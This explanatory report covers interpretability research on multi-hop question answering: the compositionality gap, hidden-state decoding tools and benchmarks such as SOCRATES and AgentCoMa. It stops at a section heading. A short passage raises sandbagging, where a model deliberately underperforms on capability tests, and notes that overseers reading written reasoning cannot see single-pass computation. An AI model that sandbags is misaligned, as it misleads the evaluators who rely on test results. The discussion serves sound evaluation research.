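# When language models compute the right intermediate step and still give the wrong answer

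## Multi-step questions, hidden states and the puzzle they raise

A multi-hop question takes two or more steps, or hops, to answer, and each hop after the first needs the result of the one before. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" is a two-hop question written as an unfinished sentence. To complete it, a reader recalls that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which uses this example, calls the song the source entity, Lennon the bridge entity and Ono the target entity. The bridge entity appears in neither the question nor the answer.

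Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, often get such questions wrong when they have to answer at once. A model may complete "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono, but fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" correctly. A model's compositionality gap is the share of questions it gets wrong as a whole among those whose parts it answers correctly. Yet researchers who look inside the model during such a failure can often find John Lennon there. The model seems to have computed the intermediate result and still given the wrong answer. Whether that is a fair description depends on what it means to "find" a person in a model.

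### From the question to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Llama model that splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the vector at every position. Part of the adjustment comes from attention, which lets a position take in information from earlier positions but never from later ones. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. In the Lennon question, the hidden states at "Imagine" can draw on "The spouse of the performer of", and those at the final "is" can draw on the whole sentence.

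The model uses the last hidden state at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities and uses these to choose the next token. Each pass through the model produces one token.

A model has the same number of layers however hard the question is. The six models that Biran and colleagues studied have between 32 and 80. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and each layer has its own learned weights, so a late layer may lack a fact that an early one can supply. In a two-hop question, if John Lennon emerges only at a late layer, the remaining layers have to supply his spouse, and they may not hold that fact. Biran and colleagues suggest that a model can run out of layers in this way. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the hops follow the order of the layers so neatly.

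Written reasoning offers a way around the problem. After each pass, the model adds the new token to its input and runs again. Once it has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name is part of the input, and every layer can work on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) states that writing tokens is the only way a transformer can pass information from a later layer back to an earlier one, and describes the written chain as a working memory.

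In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify how much a model can do without a written chain of thought. They measure the longest run of elementary operations, each depending on the last, that fits between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. The bound is 11,662 at the model's maximum text length, and doubling the length adds only 20. Some tasks exceed what a model can do in one pass. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained on a strongly sequential algebra problem answered perfectly with their written chain, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased it.

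Two recalls in a row need far fewer sequential steps than that upper bound allows. The bound doesn't show how much of its depth a trained model has learned to use, but a general shortage of sequential steps is still a poor explanation for failing to answer "Yoko Ono". It seems more promising to look at where the model stores each fact and how early the bridge entity appears.

### Reading and changing hidden states

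A hidden state is a list of thousands of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have several methods for decoding it, and these do not all support the same conclusions.

A trained probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to labeled hidden states. To detect performers, for example, they could collect hidden states from many questions about songs, label each with the right performer, and fit a function such as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state and training adjusts W and b. If the probe picks the right performers for new songs, the hidden states carry that information. But the probe can only choose among the labels in its training data, and Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that a complicated probe may pick up features the network does not use. Even a simple, accurate probe measures only whether information is available, which *What do your logits know?* (2026)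 distinguishes from whether it has a causal role. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which needs no training, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. A model normally converts only its last hidden state into vocabulary scores, by multiplying it by a fixed matrix W_U. The logit lens does the same to a hidden state h from a middle layer, giving softmax(W_U h). The top-scoring tokens show what the model would output if it had to stop there. This works because each layer adds a change to the vector it receives instead of building a new one, so vectors at different depths share roughly the same coordinates. In some models the coordinates differ too much between layers, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned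 Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports that the logit lens did not give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT Neo. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) presented the Jacobian lens, which corrects for these differences. It first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that records how changes at that layer affect the final layer, averaged over a thousand texts.

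*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to describe its own hidden states. A researcher records a hidden state while the model runs on one prompt, then runs the model on a second prompt and replaces the hidden state of a placeholder word with the recorded one. Biran and colleagues used a second prompt that lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends in "x". If a researcher replaces the hidden state of "x" with one from "Imagine", the model continues the pattern and may write that John Lennon was an English musician. Because the model answers in free text, it can name entities that researchers did not list in advance. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to recover a company's chief executive from the hidden state of the company's name, Patchscopes succeeded 47.8% of the time and a linear probe 5.0%.

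However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that in the second run, the layers after the insertion can add information that the hidden state did not contain. In the Lennon case, the hidden state might have held only something like "performer of Imagine", and the second run might have worked out that this was John Lennon. A successful reading therefore shows that the model can get to Lennon from that hidden state, but it doesn't quite show that Lennon was already in it.

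Activation patching overwrites hidden states in one run of a model with hidden states saved from another, to see what happens. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the method, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris in one run and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome in another. A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one hidden state with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to Paris, that hidden state was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

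If the answer is still Rome, the information may be elsewhere, or in several places that matter only in combination. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates, in an idealised setting, that patching one place at a time misses 30% of one mathematical class of possible interactions when there are two places and 71.4% when there are five. Researchers can also patch within a single run. Back-patching copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the model processes it again.

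### Four cases

For any attempt at a two-hop question, we can check whether a tool decodes the bridge entity from the hidden states and whether the final answer is right. The percentages below are from Biran and colleagues, who tested LLaMA 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and applied Patchscopes at the last token of the source entity.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity decodable | 63% of right answers: both hops appear to have worked | 57% of wrong answers: the intermediate result is present and the answer fails |
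| Bridge entity not decodable | 37% of right answers: the model took a shortcut, or the tool missed the bridge entity | 43% of wrong answers: the first hop failed, or the tool missed its result |

Each column adds up to 100% because Biran and colleagues sampled right and wrong answers separately, so the table does not show how often the model is right. For the wrong answers, they kept only questions where the model had completed both halves correctly when given each separately.

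The puzzle is the upper right cell, where the bridge entity is decodable but the answer is wrong. Ignorance of either fact cannot explain these cases, given how Biran and colleagues chose the questions. The 63% and 57% figures are also strikingly close, so finding John Lennon in the hidden states is little help in predicting whether the model will answer Yoko Ono. Both figures warrant some caution, because Biran and colleagues tried every pairing of a layer to read from with a layer to insert into, sampled three texts for each, and counted a success if any of them named the bridge entity. With 80 layers, the name has thousands of chances to appear.

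A model can carry the right information and still answer wrongly. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows this with a toy example. The correct answer Z is 0 or 1, each half the time. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1. Answer 0 always scores higher, so the model is wrong half the time. Yet adding 2 to the score of answer 1 recovers Z exactly, so the information reaches the output without affecting which answer scores higher.

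In the lower left cell, the intermediate step can't be decoded but the answer is right. One explanation is that the model uses a shortcut. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono may have appeared together so often in its training text that it links them directly, without passing through Lennon. To screen for this, Biran and colleagues dropped every question that a model could still answer when part of it was removed, leaving a prompt such as "The spouse of Imagine is". That removed nearly 12,000 of their 82,020 questions for LLaMA 3 70B.

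The other explanation is that the tool failed. In Anthropic's experiments with the Jacobian lens, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued passages of text and broke the lines at about the right width. This requires some internal tally of characters, but the lens showed no numbers until the experimenters asked for the length of a line. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

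### Can state, is active, is used

To say of the upper right cell that the model "knew" who performed "Imagine" is to make three claims at once, each of which needs its own test.

The model *can state* the fact if it answers correctly when asked for it in a separate question. For example, when prompted with "The performer of Imagine is", it answers John Lennon. This shows that the fact is somewhere in the model's weights and that this wording brings it out, but not what happened during the two-hop question, which was worded differently.

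The claim that the fact *is active* is about the hidden states during the two-hop question itself. The evidence for this claim comes from decoding, so all the weaknesses of probes, lenses and Patchscopes apply to it.

Whether the model uses the fact is a causal question, so testing it requires an intervention. Anthropic's researchers gave their model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and found "spider" in the hidden states at middle layers. When they replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, also distinguish recalling a bridge entity from using it. For "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", they nudge the hidden state towards Stevie Wonder and check whether the model's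 predictions move closer to those it makes when the prompt names him.

A model can represent a fact without using it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, the model read a passage in Spanish and then did one of several tasks. The word "Spanish" could be read from the model's hidden states about equally well in all of them. Replacing it there with "French" changed the answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). When the task was to continue the passage, the replacement had no effect, and the model went on in fluent Spanish.

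When the bridge entity is decodable but the answer is wrong, Biran and colleagues' selection guarantees that the model can state both facts, and Patchscopes gives decent though imperfect evidence that the bridge entity is active. It remains unclear whether the model uses the bridge entity, and a wrong answer does not settle this. For example, a model that answered "Cynthia Powell", Lennon's first wife, would have used the bridge entity and still been marked wrong.

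### Why it matters which claim is true

This puzzle matters most immediately for capability tests. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how well models reason without writing anything down, because an overseer who reads a model's written reasoning cannot see what happens inside a single pass. If a model fails such a test while its hidden states contain the correct intermediate results, it is unclear whether it lacks the ability or has all the parts and needs only a small change in prompt or training to connect them.

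Decodable intermediate results behind wrong answers suggest that a model could know much more than its answers show. Shortcuts raise the opposite worry, that when a model answers correctly, we may credit it with a chain of steps it never carried out. It is therefore unclear whether behaviour sets a lower bound on what a model knows, as is commonly assumed, and if it does, to which of the three claims that bound applies.

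Correct results inside a model that gives wrong answers could be a sign of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. But models that are not sandbagging can show the same combination when they fail two-hop questions, so an investigator would need further evidence to tell the two cases apart.

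## Tests in which models know the parts and miss the whole

Researchers can look for this kind of failure without reading hidden states. They ask a model each half of a question separately, then the whole question, and count how often it gets both halves right and the whole wrong. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes a small example with 20 two-hop questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered all 40 halves correctly but only 12 of the 20 whole questions. Google's Gemma-3-1B also got every half right, and answered 11 whole questions correctly. The typical mistake was to stop at the bridge entity. For instance, a model might answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

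### Counting the failures

Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The compositionality gap is the fraction of questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly. Qwen3-1.7B answered the parts of all 20 questions correctly but got 8 of the full questions wrong, so its gap is 40%.

When a model doesn't know every part, the failure rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions. It gets both parts right for 600 of them, and it answers the whole question correctly for 420 of those 600. For the other 180, it gets both parts right but the whole question wrong. Those 180 failures are 30% of the 600 questions but only 18% of the 1,000.

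The compositionality gap is the 30%, the model's failure rate on questions whose parts it answered correctly. The 18% is the share of the whole test on which it fails this way, and that share falls both when the model gets better at combining facts and when it has fewer facts to combine. A model that answered both parts correctly for only 50 questions, and got all 50 full questions wrong, would have a gap of 100% but would fail this way on only 5% of the test.

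Some papers report a third number, the share of questions where the model gets both parts right minus the share where it gets the whole question right. Models sometimes get a whole question right without knowing both parts, through luck or a shortcut, and these successes cancel out some of the failures in the subtraction. If that happens for 60 of the other 400 questions in the example, the model gets 480 whole questions right, or 48%, and the difference is only 12 percentage points.

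| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compositionality gap | 180 ÷ 600 | 30% |
| Failures as a share of all questions | 180 ÷ 1,000 | 18% |
| Both parts right minus whole right | 60% − 48% | 12 points |

All three results come from the same set of answers, and papers have used the word "gap" for more than one of them.

### Does the gap close as models grow?

Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's main language models at the time, on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. One of their question sets, Compositional Celebrities, combines a person's country or year of birth with a fact about that country or year, such as its capital or its winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. The gap between answering the separate questions and answering the combined one did not shrink in larger models. Later papers cite this result. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition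 is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes the gap as robust to model scale, and *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) concludes from it that scale alone will not solve the problem.

Results for newer models are less discouraging. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tests models on 18 kinds of two-step task. Some require recalling facts, while others involve arithmetic (add 100 to a number, then double it) or words (find a word's opposite, then translate it into Spanish). Each prompt gives ten solved examples and then a new input. For example, a prompt might list ten songs, each with the year its performer was born, and end with "Heartbreak Hotel". The right answer is 1935, the year Elvis Presley was born. The models had to answer at once, except for a few reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought first.

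Llama 3 3B, which has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had a gap of at least 20% on every task and 100% on the worst. Khandelwal and Pavlick then compared many models on four of the tasks, using 100 examples of each. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The benefit of size shrank as models grew, and the instruction-tuned Llama model with 405 billion parameters had no smaller a gap than the one with 70 billion.

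Part of the gap Khandelwal and Pavlick measured may come from difficulty identifying the task rather than combining the steps. The prompts never say what the task is, so the model has to work it out from the examples, which is presumably harder for a two-step task than for either step alone. When they added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model came substantially closer to closing it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) calls the earlier evidence mixed and notes that models may improve with scale, which seems fairer than saying flatly that scale does not help.

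Written reasoning reduced the gap more for OpenAI's models than for DeepSeek's. With up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that answers directly. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a gap of 31%, against 41% for its non-reasoning counterpart V3. The remaining gaps are odd, because a model that has written down the result of the first step should be able to use it in the second.

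### A gap that survives written reasoning

In *AgentCoMa*, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap in models that were free to reason in writing. Their test has 180 everyday problems, each of which requires a common-sense choice and then one arithmetic operation. In one example, a garage holds six hammers, seven screwdrivers, three extension cords, a power drill and a leaf blower, and the model must work out how many items go into a weatherproof cabinet if everything electrical has to be stored there. In the common-sense part, the model has to say which items belong in the cabinet. In the arithmetic part, it is given those items and has to say how many there are, which is 5. Every prompt included two worked examples and an instruction to answer step by step.

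Alazraki and colleagues tested 61 models and gave detailed results for 16. On average, those 16 got both parts right for 80% of the problems but solved only 51% of the whole problems. The reported 29-point gap is the difference between these averages, not the share of problems with both parts right that the models failed as a whole. Their breakdown of errors allows an estimate of that share. In 74% of the failures on whole problems, the model had solved both parts separately. The models failed 49% of whole problems, so such failures make up about 36% of all problems, or roughly 45% of those with both parts right. The same calculation gives about 59% for the six models with up to 8 billion parameters and 36% for the ten larger ones.

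Reasoning models did no better than the rest. The average difference was 27 points for ordinary instruction-tuned models, 28 for reasoning models that had learned mainly from examples, and 32 for those trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. However, Alazraki and colleagues limited every response to 2,048 tokens, and reasoning models often write more than that. The limit probably cut off some answers from OpenThinker2 32B, which solved only 62% of the easy common-sense parts, fewer than a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

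People showed no such gap. Of 45 paid volunteers with no special expertise, those who saw the separate parts got both right for 79% of the problems, and those who saw the whole problems solved 83%. (Nobody saw both versions of the same problem.)

Running out of layers is a poor explanation for the models' failures here, because a model can write "drill, extension cords, leaf blower" and then count the items. The separate questions also contain a hint. "Which items go into the cabinet?" implies that some items don't, whereas in the whole problem the model has to notice without that hint that hammers don't count.

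Alazraki and colleagues found some support for this reading inside Llama 3.1 8B. They identified the neurons (individual units of the network) most relevant to each kind of question. The neurons for whole problems overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic parts but by only 3% with those for the common-sense parts. This is consistent with the model processing the whole problem as pure arithmetic, but it is only a correlation. The longer text of the whole problems explains some of the drop in accuracy, but apparently not most of it. When the researchers added the irrelevant numbers to the common-sense parts, the model's accuracy on those parts fell from 81% to 63%, still far above its 33% on whole problems.

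The same 16 models behaved differently on Bamboogle, a set of two-fact questions that Press and colleagues wrote. With written reasoning, the models got both parts right for 53% of the questions and the whole right for 52%. In more than 80% of their failures on the whole question, they also got at least one part wrong. So writing out the steps removes most of the problem when a question only chains two facts together. The gap in AgentCoMa looks like a failure to notice that a step is needed. The failure to answer "Yoko Ono" immediately is a different problem, and a test has to forbid written reasoning to measure it.

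### Right answers that skip the bridge

Even when written reasoning is forbidden, a model can get a two-hop question right through a shortcut, such as a direct link from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris". Shortcuts let models answer questions they would otherwise fail, so the gap between knowing the parts and combining them looks smaller than it is.

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to look for intermediate answers in the hidden states of Llama 3 3B. When the model correctly translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite usually appeared in the hidden states first. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared. The lens may have missed the name, or the model may have gone straight from the film to the year.

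In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove shortcuts from the test itself. Their main example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to identify the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But it could instead have learned to associate Johansson directly with the United States, or it could ignore her and guess the United States because that is a common way to end a phrase like "hosted in the country of".

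Yang and colleagues built their dataset, SOCRATES, by pairing facts from Wikidata, a public database, to make about 100,000 test cases. They avoided questions with an obvious bridge entity, such as the country of the University of Washington, and questions where a simpler fact gives the same answer. The second restriction rules out their own Johansson example, since she was born in the United States.

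They then searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text. They dropped every question whose first and last entities appeared together in even one document, which left only 7,232 questions.

They then filter the questions a second time, separately for each model. Like Biran and colleagues, they drop a question for any model that still gets it right when part of it is missing, for example when the prompt says only "the person" instead of a name. They also exclude responses that list several candidates or state the bridge entity before the answer. Among the remaining questions where the model knows both facts, they report the share of full questions it answers correctly, which is 100% minus the compositionality gap.

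Of 41 models, the best were Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 8.4% and GPT-4o with 7.6%, so even these had gaps of more than 90%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning.

The averages hide an enormous difference between types of question, though:

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country (for example, the anthem of the country where a university is) | 82.6% | 84.5% |
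| A year (for example, the literature laureate of the year a person was born) | 6.7% | 5.7% |

Of the 7,232 questions, 6,975 have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country, because the search for shared documents removed most of the country questions. The overall score therefore mostly reflects the year questions, and the same models could have scored 50% with a different mix of questions.

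I put more weight on the contrast than on either average, because if models can take two hops through a country in a single pass, they don't have a general inability to do so. Yang and colleagues speculate that models do better with countries because facts about countries appeared more often in the training data, either together or already combined.

The search could have missed shortcuts in the country questions, since the developers of most models do not publish their training data. Yang and colleagues therefore also used Google to search the whole web for pages that mention both entities, and the high scores for some types of question held up. They also studied OLMo 7B, whose full training data is public, in the order the model saw it. They found 110 questions where the model knew both facts at some point in training, did not seem to be guessing and had never seen the first and last entities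 together. It answered only 13 of the whole questions correctly at some point, but in 12 of these cases it had learned the separate facts first, which is hard to explain by shortcuts.

SOCRATES also casts doubt on earlier tests. Yang and colleagues searched one public collection of training text and found that, for 85% of the 8,693 questions in Compositional Celebrities, the first and last entities appeared together in at least one document. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100%. GPT-3 could therefore have used shortcuts, though this doesn't prove that it did. When Yang and colleagues built a version of their own test without the safeguards, models scored about three times as high on average. Shortcuts can therefore raise scores substantially, and the original gap was probably an underestimate.

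The scores are now out of date. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and GPT-4 scored 9.7% on a different set of two-hop questions, also without written reasoning.

### Making sure that the model knows the parts

Luck can also widen the measured gap. Suppose a model can't reliably recall who performed "Imagine" but happens to answer John Lennon when asked only that. If it then gets the whole question wrong, an ordinary test counts the error as a failure to combine two known facts, even though the model couldn't reliably recall one of them.

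Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tried to screen out such cases with what they call a double-gate protocol:

1. They ask for each fact in four different wordings. The fact counts as stable only if the model gets it right every time.
2. They ask each part of the question on its own, in the form in which the whole question needs it. The model has to answer every part correctly.
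3. They ask the whole question, but count the result only if the model has passed both of the earlier checks. The failure rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that passed.

Earlier tests, including that of Press and colleagues, used only the second and third steps. When Yu and colleagues recalculated their results with this looser test, models' overall failure rates rose by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. The check for stable facts had removed 15% to 44% of the questions that the looser test would have accepted. So unstable knowledge accounts for only a modest part of the gap.

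Their main test has 390 questions about the dates of historical events. A question's depth is the number of facts it needs. At depth 2, the model has to say which of two events came first, such as the invention of the telephone or the first powered flight. Unlike in the Lennon example, there is no bridge entity. Neither date depends on the other, so the model can look up both at once and then compare them.

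Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 88% to 90% of the reworded questions correctly, suggesting that they knew the individual facts about equally well. At depth 2, however, their failure rates were 0%, 12% and 47%. Yu and colleagues attribute the spread to how developers trained the models after the initial phase, and test this idea by training models themselves.

The samples are tiny, because few questions passed both checks. Two other sets of short questions in the same paper offer a useful comparison:

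| Model | Main test, depth 2 | Larger set about dates | Mixed science and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 of 17 (0%) | 0 of 360 (0%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3 of 25 (12%) | 39 of 360 (11%) | 26 of 98 (27%) |
| DeepHermes-3-8B | 9 of 19 (47%) | 59 of 360 (16%) | 21 of 88 (24%) |

The 95% confidence interval for 0 failures out of 17 extends up to about 20%, and the interval for 9 failures out of 19 extends from about 24% to 71%. Qwen3 and DeepHermes probably differ, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. In the larger set, DeepHermes fails only 16% of the time. On another set of short questions, which Yu and colleagues deliberately made harder, the difference is large again, at 3% against 40%.

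DeepHermes's 47% is also close to chance, since each question has only two possible answers. Yang and colleagues left comparison questions out of SOCRATES because it is hard to tell knowledge from guessing when there are only two options.

The scoring adds more noise. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers, and in a check on 225 of them, it accepted only 56% of those that a human judge considered correct. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 251 apparent failures from the two additional sets in the table and attributed 28% to scoring or formatting.

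The answer key is not always right. One question in the mixed set asks for an event between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb. The expected answer is the French Revolution, which came before both. Another question asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the Moon landing. Qwen3 answered with Yuri Gagarin's flight, which also fits, but the expected answer was the Cuban Missile Crisis. Yu and colleagues describe their failure rates as upper bounds, which seems right. I would not conclude much more from the mixed set than that Qwen3 makes some mistakes.

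Failures become much more common as questions need more facts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's failure rate rose from 12% at depth 2 to 70% at depth 4 and 79% at depth 6. A longer question gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so this rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model's ability drops sharply at some depth. The failure rate also depends heavily on the type of question. At depth 4, Qwen3-8B failed 93% of the questions about putting events in order, but only 38% of those about which event came after a given one.

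### How much written reasoning recovers

The standard prompt in this test asks for one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B write up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, it correctly answered 13 of the 18 questions it had previously failed at depth 4, 7 of 10 at depth 6 and 3 of 4 at depth 8. These recovery rates of 70% to 75% are based on only 32 questions. The model had made no mistakes at depth 2.

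Accuracy fell without the few sentences of reasoning. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 122 questions about stable facts in three formats. It got 26% right with the standard prompt, 20% when it could give only an answer, and 16% with a plain prompt that mentioned neither reasoning nor formatting. Much of the drop came from the model declining to answer. It said it had insufficient evidence in 3% of cases with the standard prompt, 25% with the answer-only prompt, and 46% with the plain prompt. It gave the same answer in all three formats for only 24 of the 122 questions.

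It is risky to conclude from any one prompt that a model can't combine the facts. A model that declines to answer may have been able to work out the answer, but a test would mark it wrong either way. But when longer reasoning fixes a failure, this shows only that the model could reach the answer with more computation, not that it had already reached it the first time.

### Knowing the parts at another time

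A model that passes both of Yu and colleagues' checks can produce each fact reliably, in several wordings. That is better evidence that the model has the facts than a single correct answer, so a missing fact is unlikely to explain a wrong answer to the whole question.

But the model answers the parts and the whole in separate runs, so its scores don't show which facts were active in the run that failed. In the Lennon question, the model may have failed to retrieve Lennon, retrieved him too late, or retrieved him in time but failed to find his spouse. The scores would be the same in each case.

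A wrong answer sometimes shows how far the model got. A model that answers "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country has evidently identified the bridge entity. Most wrong answers are less informative. When a model names an unrelated person, we can infer almost nothing about whether it identified the bridge entity, so researchers have to examine the hidden states from the failed run.

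## Reading intermediate results from hidden states

In the study with the Stevie Wonder example, Yang and colleagues looked for bridge entities inside Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". At the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", they applied the logit lens and noted the probability it gave to the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They call the logarithm of that probability the entity recall score:

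recall(e₂) = log softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h)), read at the first token of e₂

Here e₂ is the bridge entity, h is the hidden state, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before computing its final scores.

A single recall score is hard to interpret because nobody knows what a high value for "Stevie" would be, so Yang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts. If the model works out who the singer is, the score for Stevie Wonder should be higher after "the singer of 'Superstition'" than after "the singer of 'Thriller'". This should happen only half the time if the model ignores the description.

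Changing the song is a fairly easy test to pass. "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder presumably appear together in a lot of text, so the title might raise his score regardless of the rest of the prompt. The second comparison keeps the song and changes the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". A higher score for the original prompt suggests that the model is responding to the word "singer" as well as to the title.

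For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises the recall score fastest and checked whether the predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured closeness as −½H(p₂, p₁) − ½H(p₁, p₂), where p₂ and p₁ are the predictions for the two-hop and one-hop prompts and H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when the predictions differ more. A model with random weights scored about 50%, which is again the chance level.

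| Share of prompts that pass, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changing the song or other source entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, changing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop gets stronger as the models grow, but the evidence for the second does not. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap doesn't shrink in larger models. They also suggest that there may be a basic limitation in how developers design or train these models.

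The contrast may partly come from the tests, though. The first-hop test compares two different prompts, whereas the second-hop test measures the effect of a tiny change at one position and one layer. If a large model already represents Stevie Wonder strongly enough, strengthening that representation slightly may not help. The flat results for the second hop would then be little evidence about whether the model uses what it has recalled.

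As in the SOCRATES test, results varied greatly with the type of question. For prompts that ask for the president of the country with a given national anthem, the first-hop test succeeded 92% to 100% of the time when the anthem changed, and the second-hop test succeeded 82% to 89% of the time. The bridge entity in these prompts is a country, as it was in the SOCRATES questions on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored high. However, the 70-billion-parameter model passed the second-hop test more than 80% of the time on only five of the 52 question types.

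Yang and colleagues found that models often recall the bridge entity. However, they did not separate prompts that the models answered correctly from those they got wrong, so their results do not show whether models recall the bridge entity when they answer incorrectly.

### The bridge entity behind wrong answers

Biran and colleagues did make this separation. They sampled up to 50 queries for each type of bridge entity from those that a model got wrong despite having learned both facts, which gave between 202 and 595 failures per model. For comparison, they also sampled between 172 and 656 queries that each model had answered correctly.

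They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the source entity ("Imagine") to look for the bridge entity, and at the last token of the whole prompt ("is") to look for the final answer.

| Model | Bridge entity decoded: right answers | Bridge entity decoded: wrong answers | Correct final answer decoded: right answers | Correct final answer decoded: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 73% | 47% |
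| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 71% | 33% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 74% | 40% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 86% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 80% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 77% | 52% |

In four of the six models, the rate at which the bridge entity could be decoded differed by at most 6 percentage points between right and wrong answers. For the final answer, the rate differed by 15 to 38 points in all six models. The difference between success and failure therefore seems to arise mostly after the first hop. Patchscopes also decoded the bridge entity at the last token of the prompt in 25% to 67% of failures, which suggests that the name often reaches the position where the model produces its answer.

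The last column shows that in half of LLaMA 3 70B's failures, Patchscopes found the correct final answer at the position where the model then wrote something else. This is stranger than the puzzle this report began with because, taken literally, it means the model had both John Lennon and Yoko Ono and still did not answer "Yoko Ono".

The decoding results give only modest support to Biran and colleagues' explanation that the bridge entity emerges too late. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. It also appeared later for wrong answers in three other models, though by as little as 0.2 layers, and slightly earlier in the remaining two. Back-patching provides stronger evidence for their explanation.

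### Did Patchscopes find the name or produce it?

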